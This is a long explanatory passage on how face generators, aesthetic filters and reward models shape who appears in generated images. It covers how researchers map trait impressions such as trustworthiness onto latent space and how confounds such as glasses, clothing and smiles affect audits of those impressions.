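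The StyleGAN models in these experiments date from 2018 to 2021. Most text-to-image systems now use diffusion or a related method, and their makers have added stages that StyleGAN's pipeline lacked.

The LAION-5B dataset is too large to sort by hand, so the organization behind it built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores how good an image looks. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images that this model had selected. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5 with the roughly 625,000 that scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for "high-quality" images. Captions that mention women were more common in the smaller set than expected by chance, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. In the smaller set, 15,706 captions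 contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

Taylor and colleagues found that the predictor had learned from scores given mainly by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. These raters' tastes may therefore have helped decide who appears in the training data. But people rarely mention in captions that someone is white, so caption counts can't show whether the filter favours white people. The counts also don't show whether the women who pass the filter smile more than the men, which an auditor would need to know to calculate D.

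*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested the same predictor on skin tone by lightening or darkening the skin in 210 real portraits. Both changes lowered the score on average. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered it by a similar amount, which suggests that altered pixels affect the score more than skin tone does. On 54 generated faces, the predictor seemed to score darker skin much higher. In the real portraits, the remaining difference favored lighter skin and was less than a sixth as large. An audit that used only generated faces would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the difference.

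Xu's result doesn't contradict Taylor's. Changing the brightness of someone's skin leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, while a filter selects whole photographs, which may differ in lighting, clothes and pose as well as who is shown.

Reward models, which predict which images people will prefer, can also affect the faces after a generator's initial training. Developers use them to fine-tune the generator or to pick the best of several outputs. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) took images of people from known groups and repeatedly adjusted the random noise behind each one to raise its score, using prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. With two of the reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as white after the adjustments. With ImageReward, over 39% of the images of women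 became images of men. This procedure optimizes for the score much more strongly than choosing the best of four pictures does, so the figures show the direction of the scores' effect rather than how much ordinary outputs change. Fine-tuning may also change faces in other directions, since Mannering and colleagues found that it made them younger and more feminine.

The nearest equivalent of truncation in diffusion models is guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) explains that the obvious ways of truncating a diffusion model produce blurry images, so researchers looked for another way to trade variety for quality. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

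guided = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

The formula has the same form as truncation's, but s is usually greater than 1, while ψ is less than 1. Truncation pulls every face towards one average, whereas guidance pushes an image away from the unprompted prediction in a direction that depends on the prompt. If the model links "nurse" with women, a higher s may strengthen that link, but truncation would favour women only if their faces were already close to the average.

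Higher guidance reduces variety in faces. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) found that higher guidance gave fewer visible faults but less varied poses and expressions in a diffusion model that reconstructs a person's face from a face-recognition code. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that the mix of people can also change with the guidance scale, and that a correction that works at one scale may fail at another.

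The newer systems also differ greatly from one another. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) measured how far the racial mix of faces from eight text-to-image models lay from a reference mix, and found distances from 0.23 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. It is hard to tell how much of this variation comes from the training images, because developers have become reluctant to describe them. Taylor and colleagues note that the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, describes the training data only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic images and filtered public ones.

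## How are trait impressions mapped onto latent space?

Truncation, filters and new training photographs all change which part of latent space a generator's faces come from. An auditor can use a trait map to predict how such a change affects trait ratings, without asking people to rate every new set of faces. To build the map, the auditor has people rate one large sample of faces and fits a formula to their ratings. The formula predicts how trustworthy or smart any other generated face would look. It also gives the edit that should make people trust a face more.

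### A thousand faces and 34 questions

Peterson and colleagues generated about 10,000 faces with StyleGAN2 at ψ = 0.75 and filtered them by hand, rejecting any with a distorted face, a second person, a hand or an implausible headdress. They kept the first 1,004 that passed.

Some of their 34 questions are about visible features, such as age, weight and hair colour. Others are about traits (trustworthy, dominant, smart, electable) or require guesses about the person's politics, religion or sexuality. Seven are about race or ethnicity. One asks whether the picture looks like it was taken outdoors, to check whether the setting influenced people's impressions. It probably didn't, since the average absolute correlation between this question and the others was 0.08.

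The raters were 4,157 Mechanical Turk workers, many of whom took part more than once. In each session, a worker looked at 25 sample faces to get a sense of the range, then rated 100 random faces on a single question, plus 20 repeats to check consistency. After exclusions, each face had about 31 ratings per question, or just over a million ratings in all. The 1.3 million judgements in the public files, which Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues released as *One Million Impressions*, seem to include the repeats.

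For each question, the researchers fitted a weighted sum to the average ratings:

rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

Here z₁ to z₅₁₂ are a face's latent coordinates, which the mapping network outputs. Karras and colleagues call these coordinates w, but Peterson and colleagues call them z and use w for the weights.

With 512 weights and only 1,004 faces, an ordinary regression could fit quirks of the sample and predict poorly for new faces. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They tested each map only on faces left out of the fit, by dividing the sample into ten parts, fitting the weights on nine, predicting the ratings in the tenth, and repeating this for every part.

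To change how a face looks to people, they add a multiple of the weights to its coordinates:

z′ = z + βw

β (beta) sets the size of the change, and a negative β reverses it. For example, in an invented map with two coordinates, rating = 50 + 4z₁ + 3z₂, the weights are w = (4, 3). A face at (1, 0) has a predicted rating of 54. With β = 0.4, it moves to (2.6, 1.2), and its predicted rating becomes 50 + 10.4 + 3.6 = 64. The prediction always changes by β times the sum of the squared weights (here 0.4 × 25 = 10), so a user can calculate the β needed for any target rating.

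The edit also works on photographs of real people, once the user has found a point in latent space that produces a similar face. Peterson and colleagues trained a network to make a first guess of that point. They then adjusted the guess step by step to make the generated face as similar as possible to the one in the photograph, measuring similarity with a face-recognition network.

For an auditor, a linear map has the further advantage that it splits a gap between groups into two factors:

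predicted gap = w · (average z of women − average z of men)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If women in the invented example average 0.5 more than men on z₁ and the same on z₂, the gap is 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. The generator determines the difference between the averages, and the raters' answers determine the weights. As before, the association is multiplied by the trait link, but now across 512 coordinates instead of for a single smile. But if raters give women extra points for being women, the weights will include that bonus wherever women's coordinates differ from men's, and we can't use the formula to tell whether people were rewarding the smile or the gender.

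### How well do the maps predict?

For most questions, the maps predicted more than half of the variation in average ratings among the left-out faces (R² from above 0.5 to almost 0.8). They did worse for "typical", "familiar" and "gay". R² can be low because the map is poor or because the raters disagree, so Peterson and colleagues compared each R² with a ceiling, the squared correlation between the average ratings from two random halves of the raters. "Familiar" and "looks like you" came closest to their ceilings. Different faces are familiar to different people, and a map of average ratings can capture only what the raters have in common.

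The researchers conclude that their accuracy approaches the agreement between raters, but their ceiling, as they describe it, is lower than the true limit. If two halves of the ratings correlate at 0.80, for example, their ceiling is the square of that, 0.64. All the ratings together would then have a reliability of 0.89, so a perfect map would reach an R² of 0.89. A map with an R² of 0.60 would look nearly perfect against their ceiling, although it missed a third of the variance that could be predicted.

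Adding faces made the maps more accurate up to the full 1,000, except for masculinity and femininity, where accuracy levelled off earlier. Increasing the number of raters per face from five to 30 also helped considerably, except on questions about age and gender, where people mostly agree. The number of coordinates mattered less. When the researchers replaced the 512 coordinates with principal components, ten seemed to be enough for most of the variation, though some questions gained considerably from more.

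Harrison and colleagues also used ten components in their slider experiments, which had a poor result for "trustworthy." The two sets of components are not identical, but if ten dimensions hold most of what people agree on, it becomes more likely that the participants disagreed and less likely that the sliders were the main problem.

To test whether the edits change people's impressions, Peterson and colleagues ran 20 experiments with 1,000 new participants. Each experiment tested one of ten traits, using either generated faces or real ones from the Chicago Face Database. Participants saw 50 faces, each shown at the average level of the trait and at half a standard deviation below and above it. Ratings rose with the level in 19 of the 20 experiments. The exception was familiarity in real faces, and the researchers had included familiarity because its map was poor.

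These tests show that the edits move ratings in the intended direction. A stricter test would check whether a face set half a standard deviation above the average is also rated half a standard deviation above it. The individual answers are public, so anyone can run this test.

### Trustworthy, dominant and smart

Across the 1,004 faces, trustworthiness and dominance correlated at −0.81, whereas previous studies typically found about −0.2. Ratings for "smart" were almost unrelated to those for "trustworthy" (0.02) and "attractive" (0.01), although earlier work had found correlations as high as 0.8.

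"Smart" and "attractive" show no link partly because the sample includes children's faces, which could hide a link that exists at every age. In an invented example, a fifth of the faces are children's, and the two ratings correlate at 0.4 among both children and adults, with a standard deviation of 10 points for each rating within each group. If children score 20 points lower than adults on "smart" and 12.5 points higher on "attractive", the correlation across all the faces is exactly zero.

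When the researchers recalculated the correlations within narrower age ranges, they found that children's faces did not explain the strong opposition between "trustworthy" and "dominant".

Smiles might explain why trustworthiness and dominance are so negatively correlated. Many earlier studies used neutral faces, whereas StyleGAN2's faces often smile, and a smile could make a person look more trustworthy and less dominant. If the correlation is still −0.2 among equally happy-looking faces, happiness ratings would have to correlate at about 0.87 with trustworthiness and −0.87 with dominance for smiles to account for the rest. These correlations are strong, but "happy" and "outgoing" correlate at 0.93 in the same data.

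Because the two traits are so strongly opposed, making a face look more trustworthy will usually make it look less dominant too. Peterson and colleagues can hold one trait constant by removing the part of the edit that the two maps share:

s − t × (s · t) / (t · t)

Here s holds the weights for the trait to change, and t holds the weights for the trait to keep constant. If s = (4, 3) and t = (5, 0), then s · t = 20 and t · t = 25, so the formula subtracts 0.8 × (5, 0) = (4, 0) from s and leaves (0, 3). Moving a face along (0, 3) changes the predicted rating for the first trait but not for the second.

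In *Face evaluation*, Todorov, Oh and colleagues (2025) give the example of electability. Making a face look more electable also makes it look more dominant, but if dominance is held constant, the face gets a more positive expression instead. This correction applies only to the predicted rating. Because of entanglement, an edit can still change other features. For example, making a face look smarter also adds glasses.

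### A weaker map for "Black"

The maps fell further short of their ceilings for some racial categories than for other questions, and the gap for "Black" was among the largest. Peterson and colleagues suspect that the sample contained too few Black faces for the formula to learn from, as the distribution of the ratings suggests.

The researchers also considered a shortage of Black raters an unlikely cause, because Black participants were the second-largest group (458 people) and the maps for some groups with fewer raters had smaller gaps. The mostly white raters didn't seem to apply one stereotype to every minority either, since the ratings for the different categories were not strongly correlated. The researchers can't rule out that StyleGAN2's coordinates describe Black faces less well.

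Truncation probably made the shortage worse. If the Black share at ψ = 0.75 lies between the 5.5% and 0.8% that Pries and colleagues counted at ψ = 1 and ψ = 0.5, only about 8 to 55 of the 1,004 faces were Black. FFHQ and the sampling setting would then be enough to explain the shortage, without any further bias in how StyleGAN2 learned. Fitting a new map to a sample with many more Black faces would show how much of the gap remains.

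### One map for each person

All these maps predict average ratings, which are very stable. Todorov and colleagues report that two groups of raters, more than ten years apart, gave the same faces average trustworthiness ratings that correlated at 0.88. But a stable average may not describe many individual raters. They also report that features of the face explain less than 10% of the meaningful variation in trustworthiness judgements.

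In *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022), 99 people judged 120 neutral faces. Differences between the faces accounted for about 60% of the reliable variation in judgements of masculinity and femininity, but under 4% for trustworthiness. Kramer and colleagues had put the shared part of trustworthiness judgements at 59%, using different photographs and only ten raters, so the exact split is far from settled. Both studies found less agreement about trustworthiness than about gender.

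Albohn and colleagues therefore built a separate map for each person. A participant sorts 300 faces into "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "neither", and the researchers average the latent coordinates of each pile. They then compute

M = N + C(A − B)

where A, B and N are the averages of the trustworthy, untrustworthy and "neither" piles. Subtracting B from A removes whatever the two piles have in common. If half the faces in each pile have long hair, for instance, hair length largely cancels out. What remains is the person's own latent direction for trustworthiness. N supplies a starting face, and C sets how far to move it.

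The first trial produced ten maps, five for trustworthiness and five for masculinity. The coordinates of the most masculine faces in different people's maps correlated at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.54 for the most trustworthy faces, which differed widely in apparent age and gender. Even 0.54 may overstate the agreement, because all the maps start from similar "neither" faces. The trial showed that the method works, but with five people per question it was too small to measure how much people differ.

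### Why the researchers had to remove the smiles

StyleGAN2 generates so many smiling faces that the 300 faces were not taken directly from it. In tests by Albohn and colleagues, a pool with too many smiling faces produced maps that also looked too "smiley". This is likely in part because the starting face is the average of the "neither" pile. If most faces in that pile are smiling, the average will be too, and so will the faces near it on the map.

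The researchers instead collected 2,484 photographs of neutral faces, mostly from research databases, and found the point in latent space that matched each one. They made each test face by averaging ten of these points, picked at random, and adding a little random noise. Toothy smiles still appeared at the trustworthy end of the maps. All the faces were neutral, so people had apparently judged those that seemed to smile faintly as more trustworthy, and the maps exaggerated the resemblance to a smile.

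This solution reduces variety. Averaging ten random points shrinks the spread by a factor of √10, so before the noise is added, averaging works like truncation at ψ = 0.32.

For later experiments, described in *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations* (2025), Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov continued training the FFHQ model on 47,724 photographs of neutral faces. The photographs came from FFHQ, a celebrity collection, research databases and the web. They included only faces that Albohn judged neutral or nearly so and that emotion-recognition software classified the same way. The researchers then ran the software on 30,000 faces from each generator. It classified most of the original model's faces as happy and most of the new model's as neutral. Because the same software had helped select the training photographs, this check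 would miss any expression that the software consistently misclassifies as neutral.

Removing smiling faces can also change the mix of people in a dataset. According to classifier figures from Karakas and colleagues, 38% of the women and 50% of the men in FFHQ are not smiling, so keeping only those photographs would lower the share of women from 58% to 51%. Albohn and colleagues report that their new model, which also drew on other sources, is still diverse in gender, race and age. An auditor who switched to it would still need to remeasure every association.

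*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* maps trustworthiness with a three-dimensional model of the human face instead of Flickr portraits. The model lets researchers control individual features precisely.

### Does a person's own map work better?

If these maps capture personal taste, people's ratings should rise more steeply along their own map than along other people's. In one of the later experiments, 19 to 34 people per question rated faces from their own map and from other people's. The table shows how many points their ratings rose per step along each kind of map, calculated from the published regressions.

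| Question | Own map | Other people's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Attractiveness | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Familiarity | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The differences are statistically significant for attractiveness and familiarity but not for age. An average map therefore works well for masculinity or age, but misses much of people's individual taste in attractiveness and nearly everything about familiarity. Todorov and colleagues say that people's own maps also predict their trustworthiness judgements better than an average map does.

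Some of the variation between maps is noise. When participants judged the same faces twice, their answers correlated at 0.69 for masculinity but only 0.42 for trustworthiness. In the same experiment, less consistent participants had less typical maps of masculinity but not of trustworthiness, which suggests that the unusual trustworthiness maps reflected real differences in taste. In the next experiment, less consistent participants had less typical maps even for the more personal judgements.

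Albohn and colleagues recommend at least 300 faces per participant because the resulting images changed little after 300 to 400. The directions in latent space, however, kept getting closer to the final version up to 1,000 faces. This was partly inevitable because the final version included all the earlier answers, but it means that an image can look convincing before the direction used to make it has stabilized.

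The maps for trustworthiness also changed perceived masculinity, which they were not meant to alter. Each step towards "trustworthy" raised trust ratings by 0.21 points and lowered masculinity ratings by 0.33.

"Trustworthy" also means different things for different tasks. In the last experiment, people sorted faces by whom they would trust to fix their car, watch their child or invest their money. A separate group of 221 people then rated faces made from the resulting maps. Each number is again the change in rating per step.

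| Would you trust this person to … | Car map | Child map | Money map |
|---|---|---|---|
| fix your car? | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| watch your child? | −0.39 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| invest your money? | 0.14 | −0.12 | 0.43 |

Making someone look like a more trustworthy mechanic made people less willing to leave a child with that person. If auditors ask only how trustworthy a face looks, each rater is left to imagine a task, and a gap between women and men could shrink or reverse depending on the task they imagine.

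### Do trait maps revive physiognomy?

Physiognomy is the belief that a person's face reveals their character. It dates to ancient Greece, became popular in the 18th and 19th centuries, and later contributed to Nazi persecution. A formula that turns a photograph into a trustworthiness score can look like a modern version of it.

Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, made this objection to a different model, which Safra and colleagues had used to score portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The scores rose over time, which Safra's team took as a sign that social trust had grown. Spanton and Guest reply that looking trustworthy is not the same as trusting others or deserving trust. They add that the model had learned only from white faces and that its scores correlated at just 0.22 with human ratings of real faces. Better data can fix those last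 two faults, but they also object that even a model of perceptions alone "still systematizes this human bias", which applies to any trait map.

The map makers answer that they are studying the bias. The *One Million Impressions* page warns that the ratings do not necessarily reflect anyone's real character or abilities, and that ignoring this can perpetuate the biases. Jordan Suchow, one of its creators, said in a press release reprinted by Innovation Toronto, "What we're doing here is studying people's stereotypes". His colleague Stefan Uddenberg told Chicago Booth Review, in *Looking for a Trustworthy Face?* (2022), that the maps show what Americans in general think a trustworthy or smart person looks like. That claim is too broad, because the raters were Mechanical Turk workers, about 71% of them white only, and people disagree so much about which faces look trustworthy.

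The reply is sound about accuracy, since predicting a stereotype doesn't require the stereotype to be true. But other researchers have misread this kind of work. According to *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020), Wu and Zhang, who tried to detect criminality from photographs, saw Todorov's studies of first impressions as a hint that faces and personality are linked. Todorov, however, had written that early psychologists found little evidence for such a link.

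Even someone who understands the distinction can do harm with a trait map. For example, an employer who ranked applicants' photographs by predicted competence would apply the raters' stereotypes to every applicant. Todorov told Chicago Booth Review that profiling people from their faces in this way is "deeply problematic".

Manipulation doesn't depend on the stereotypes being true either. According to Futurism, Suchow acknowledged that people could use the technology to boost or tarnish a public figure's reputation. Peterson and colleagues, who hold a patent on the method, warn that subtle edits to a face may be hard to detect. They argue for publishing the methods and data so that others can develop detectors, and for considering regulation. Detectors would help against edited photographs, but not if someone uses the map to choose among unedited ones. Uddenberg suggests that a wedding photographer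 could use it to pick, from a hundred pictures, the ones that give the right impression. A political campaign could do the same with pictures of its candidate.

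## Does the smile, the suit or the pair of glasses itself change the impression?

Moving a StyleGAN2 face towards "smart" on a trait map also gives it glasses. The glasses themselves may make people look smart, or raters could be responding to something that comes with them. In StyleGAN2's random faces, people with glasses are more often men, and they may also be older and more formally dressed. Researchers call it confounding when two features occur together and the effect of one is mistaken for the effect of the other.

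Suppose raters give older faces an average intelligence rating of 4.5 and younger faces 4, and ignore glasses. A generator makes 100 faces of each age, and 40 of the older faces and 10 of the younger ones have glasses. The faces with glasses then average 4.4 and those without average 4.2, although the glasses have no effect. Adding more faces or raters would only make the estimate of this misleading difference more precise.

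The confounder can also be a feature of the photograph, such as the camera's distance from the face. In *Perspective Distortion from Interpersonal Distance Is an Implicit Visual Cue* (2012), 18 people rated photographs taken from two distances. They rated the faces in the more distant shots as more trustworthy, competent and attractive, by 0.20 to 0.31 standard deviations. If people in suits usually sit for a photographer and people in T-shirts usually take selfies, the effect of camera distance will look like an effect of the suit.

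### Adjusting, matching and editing

An auditor can try to remove confounding with a regression, like the one that Grissom and colleagues fitted to the discriminator's scores:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × glasses + b₂ × age + b₃ × masculinity + b₄ × formal dress

Here b₁ is the estimated effect of glasses. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives three conditions for treating such a weight as a causal effect. A weighted sum must describe the data reasonably well, no relevant attribute may be missing, and the formula must leave out anything that the glasses change. For example, if glasses make a face look less attractive and this in turn makes it look less intelligent, adjusting for attractiveness would hide part of the effect of glasses.

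Perceived age would cause the same problem if glasses made people look older. In *Do Glasses Modulate Age Perception?*, Brunet and Sharp (2020) digitally added glasses to photographs of 50 young adults and to artificially aged versions of those photographs, and found a rather small effect on perceived age. Adjusting for age should therefore be fairly safe.

An attribute missing from the regression is harder to deal with, because the results don't reveal that it is missing. Kleisner, Priplatova and colleagues (2013), in *Trustworthy-Looking Face Meets Brown Eyes*, had 105 people rate photographs of 80 Czech students. Brown-eyed students were rated more trustworthy than blue-eyed ones. Adjusting for attractiveness and dominance strengthened the link, raising eye colour's share of the otherwise unexplained variation from 5% to 20%. But the brown-eyed men also had different face shapes, including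 broader mouths with upturned corners. When the researchers swapped the eye colours in Photoshop and had 106 new people rate the photographs, the average rating barely changed. They concluded that people were responding to face shape.

Their test of the swap could have missed a real effect, though. As the paper describes it, they averaged the rating changes for men and for women, but each average mixed faces whose eyes went from blue to brown with faces whose eyes went from brown to blue. If brown eyes did make faces look more trustworthy, the gains and losses would largely cancel out. Subtracting each face's blue-eyed rating from its brown-eyed rating would avoid this.

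Instead of adjusting, an auditor can match each face wearing glasses to one without them, of the same perceived age and gender and in similar clothes. Matching doesn't require a formula for the ratings, but it balances only the attributes that someone has measured, and matches can be scarce. Classifiers found glasses on 9% of StyleGAN2's women, and few of those will also be young and wearing a suit.

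To test whether a feature such as glasses changes the impression, the auditor can edit it into a face and compare the ratings of the two versions. Photoshop can do this for glasses or eye colour because the rest of the picture stays the same. A smile moves the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so a face generator can probably draw it more convincingly. However, the generator's latent directions are entangled, so adding a smile may also change other features.

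### A grid of faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues developed a way to edit several attributes of a StyleGAN2 face separately. They began with 5,000 random faces and had five people answer each question about each face. The questions covered gender, age, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake the image looked. They used people rather than a classifier because a classifier might have learned the associations they wanted to remove.

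For each attribute, they fitted a linear formula like a trait map's, whose weights give the latent direction. They then removed the overlap between directions, with the same correction that Peterson and colleagues use to hold one trait constant. Let v be the direction for glasses and u the direction for age, scaled to a length of 1 (a unit vector). The corrected direction for glasses is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

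For example, if v = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then v·u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6) from v gives v′ = (0.8, −0.6). The product v′·u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so moving a face along v′ doesn't change its predicted age.

The correction makes each step less effective. One step along v raises the predicted score for glasses by v·v = 5, but a step along v′ raises it by only v·v′ = 1. To get the same change, the auditor needs five corrected steps, which move the face 5 units through latent space instead of the 2.2 units of one step along v. The more two directions overlap, the further the edit must go, and the more likely it is to spoil the face.

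With several attributes, subtracting the overlaps one at a time can fail, because removing the overlap with formal dress may bring back some overlap with age if those two directions aren't perpendicular. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore first convert the other directions into a set of mutually perpendicular directions that spans the same space, then subtract the overlap with each.

To build each grid, the researchers took a random face and moved it to the point where the formulas for all the chosen attributes were at their neutral values. They then stepped both ways along each corrected direction. Each grid had eight faces, one for every combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 grids and had people label all 8,000 images, because the edits didn't always work. In one case, people saw a man where the generator was supposed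 to draw a woman, and the researchers used that label. After they removed images that looked fake or ambiguous, 5,713 remained.

The grids changed the researchers' conclusion about two gender classifiers. On photographs of parliamentarians, both made the most mistakes with dark-skinned women. On the grids, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, while hair length, age and facial hair mattered. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the photographs had short hair, so the effects of hair and skin were hard to separate.

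### Why perpendicular directions can still change two things

In the examples that Balakrishnan and colleagues show, shortening the hair without the correction also made faces more masculine, and the correction removed this. But it guarantees only that the formula's prediction stays constant, and the formula can be wrong about the image. Suppose that perceived age is really

30 + 10a + 2g²

where a is the position along the age direction and g the position along the corrected glasses direction. In a sample spread evenly on both sides of g = 0, a linear formula will find no relation between g and age. Yet moving a face from g = 0 to g = 2 makes it look eight years older.

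Something similar may have happened in the grids. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, even though facial hair was labelled and the correction was supposed to hold it constant. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings. Nobody had labelled earrings, so the correction had no direction to subtract and the regression had no variable for them. The researchers noticed only after collecting all the answers. An auditor who edits glasses should look through the pairs for unexpected changes before deciding which attribute questions to ask.

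### Six versions of the same face

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, used a newer generator, EG3D, which models the head in three dimensions. From each random starting face, or seed, they made six versions, one man and one woman for each apparent race (white, Black and East Asian). They tried to keep everything else roughly the same.

One person checked 1,000 seeds for realism and for whether each seed's six versions showed the intended groups, and kept 300. A program then picked 100 with varied face shapes. The researchers changed the pose, lighting, age and expression of the 600 faces, which gave 10,200 images. Nine people answered each question about an image's skin type, gender, age, expression and realism, and their answers generally followed the intended changes. Raters also judged whether two images showed the same person.

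Hand-picking makes the faces better but narrows what the results apply to. If 70% of the seeds drop out, partly because the generator edits them poorly, the rest represent faces that it edits well. Liang and colleagues also used a classifier's labels of 100,000 faces to find the directions for race and gender, so any associations the classifier had learned could have entered the edits. They acknowledge that their edits sometimes changed other attributes.

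### From testing software to testing impressions

Both designs tested face-analysis software, gender classifiers in 2020 and face recognition in 2023. They measured the software's errors against human answers. Neither study collected judgments of whether anyone looked trustworthy or intelligent.

The auditor would edit smiles, glasses or clothes and try to hold gender, age and skin colour constant. One group of people should check what each edit changed and another should rate the traits, because the trait ratings are the result of the test. Liang and colleagues whited out everything except the head to remove distractions, but that would be a mistake here because it would also remove the suit.

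Each rater should see only one version of a face, partly so that they don't guess the purpose of the study. If an image looks fake, the auditor should discard both it and its matched version. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded images individually, which suits a regression but leaves some faces without their matched versions.

With a single-rater agreement of 0.25, five raters per image would give a reliability of 0.63 and nine would give 0.75. Either is enough for an average over hundreds of faces, as long as many different people take part, but not for identifying which particular faces benefit from glasses.

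It would also help to include a sham edit, which moves a face as far through latent space as the real edit but in a direction that changes nothing people notice. If ratings still fall, the editing itself has made the face less appealing.

### Glasses, clothes and smiles in real photographs

Adding glasses to real photographs, with no face generator involved, raised ratings of intelligence in an experiment by Eggleston, Flavell and colleagues (2020), *Culturally learned first impressions occur rapidly and automatically*. They used Photoshop to add glasses to 24 photographs of white people with neutral expressions. Each of 39 participants saw half the faces with glasses and half without. On a nine-point scale, the faces averaged 6.31 for intelligence with glasses and 5.12 without.

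The effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.72, mostly shows how consistently people rated faces as more intelligent with glasses. The calculation uses each rater's average over many faces and leaves out the differences between generous and strict raters, so the value doesn't mean that glasses explain 72% of why some people look more intelligent than others.

An auditor can't remove the influence of glasses just by telling raters to ignore them. When Eggleston and colleagues gave another group that instruction, the difference was still 0.74 points. It was 1.05 points in a group that saw each face for a tenth of a second. Six-year-olds also picked people with glasses as more intelligent, but four-year-olds did not.

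Not every study found the same effect. *The Effect of Wearing Eyeglasses on the Perception of Attractiveness* (AlRyalat, Jumaah and colleagues, 2022) asked 517 Jordanian students to rate four people with and without digitally added glasses. On a ten-point scale, glasses lowered attractiveness by 1.4 to 2.2 points and intelligence by 0.1 to 0.7, though the change in intelligence was not significant for one of the men. The researchers suspect a stigma attached to glasses in Jordan. But all the students saw both versions of each person, and the faces already averaged above 8 for intelligence without glasses, which left little room for a rise. With only four faces, the results also may not generalize to other people, however many students rated them.

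The type of glasses matters too. The Jury Expert's *The Glasses Stereotype Revisited* (2013) describes an experiment in which 76 people rated 26 faces without glasses, with thick full rims and with rimless glasses. Both types made people look more intelligent and successful, but full rims also made them look less attractive, and rimless glasses made them look more trustworthy. Graham and Ritchie's British study, *Making a Spectacle of Yourself* (2019), found that sunglasses made people look less trustworthy, but ordinary glasses had no significant effect on perceived trustworthiness, competence or attractiveness. A latent direction for "glasses" could add any of these types, so the auditor needs to check which one it adds.

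The evidence on clothes comes from nine experiments. In most of them, participants saw 36 photographs of men, half Black and half white, paired with tops that other people had judged to look richer or poorer. The differences were subtle, and people describing the clothes almost never called them rich or poor. In eight experiments, participants rated the men 0.44 to 1.84 points more competent in the richer clothes, on a nine-point scale. In the ninth, participants chose between two equally competent-looking faces and picked the one in richer clothes 69% of the time. Neither a warning to ignore the clothes nor a $100 prize for accuracy removed the effect.

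Suits and ties probably accounted for part of the difference, which was 1.78 points in an experiment that included them and 0.76 in the next, which replaced them with plain shirts and other casual tops. Each experiment had only 36 participants, so the exact drop is uncertain, but clothes clearly matter even when nobody is dressed formally. Harrison and colleagues' yes-or-no question about formal clothes would miss this. All the faces were men's, so the experiments can't show whether a suit changes impressions of women as much.

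For smiling, *Effects of Facial Expression and Facial Gender on Judgment of Trustworthiness* (2018) reports the average trust ratings that 27 people gave to photographs of women and men.

| | Angry | Neutral | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.81 | 4.12 | 4.76 |
| Men | 2.59 | 3.69 | 4.16 |
| Difference | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The effect size for expression is very large (an eta squared of 0.80), but much of it comes from the angry faces. Changing a neutral expression to a happy one raises ratings by 0.64 points for women and 0.47 for men, while changing it to an angry one lowers them by 1.31 for women and 1.10 for men. An auditor who compares smiling faces only with neutral ones would probably find an effect smaller than 0.80.

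Even a slight smile can make a face seem more trustworthy. In *Facial Trustworthiness Judgments in Children with ASD* (2014), 30 children, some of them autistic, rated faces with weak happy expressions. Happiness at 25% of full intensity raised trust ratings by an average of 1.0 points, and at 50% by 1.6. A yes-or-no label for smiling would not capture this difference.

People don't always act on a higher rating. For *In smiles we trust?* (2020), about 260 people decided how much money to entrust to a partner after reading a description and seeing a photograph. Across all the descriptions, a smile had no significant effect (an eta squared of 0.003). With an ordinary description, people invested 36 cents in a smiling partner and 30 in one with a neutral face. They also invested more in a smiling partner described as having features of borderline personality. Since the overall effect was close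 to zero, a smile presumably reduced investment in the remaining partner, who was described as antisocial. People may read a smile as friendly or manipulative depending on what else they know. Raters in an audit are told nothing about the person, so the results may not apply when people know more.

Culture also shapes how intelligent and honest smiling people look, according to *Be careful where you smile* (Krys, Vauclair and Hassan, 2016). In Plus Relocation's summary of the paper, people in Germany, Switzerland, China and Malaysia rated smiling faces as more intelligent, while people in Japan, India, Iran, South Korea and Russia rated them as less intelligent. If editing a smile into the same pictures raises intelligence ratings in Germany and lowers them in Japan, the difference must come from the raters.

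### How much comes from the generator?

If people rate a photograph with and without Photoshopped glasses, the difference in ratings comes from the glasses and how those people respond to them, so it doesn't measure anything about a generator. An auditor can estimate the same effect from random faces, by matching them or adjusting for other features, but only after measuring every relevant feature that tends to come with glasses. If the auditor adds the glasses by editing in latent space, the difference also includes the effects of anything else the generator changes, such as changing the apparent age by a few years.

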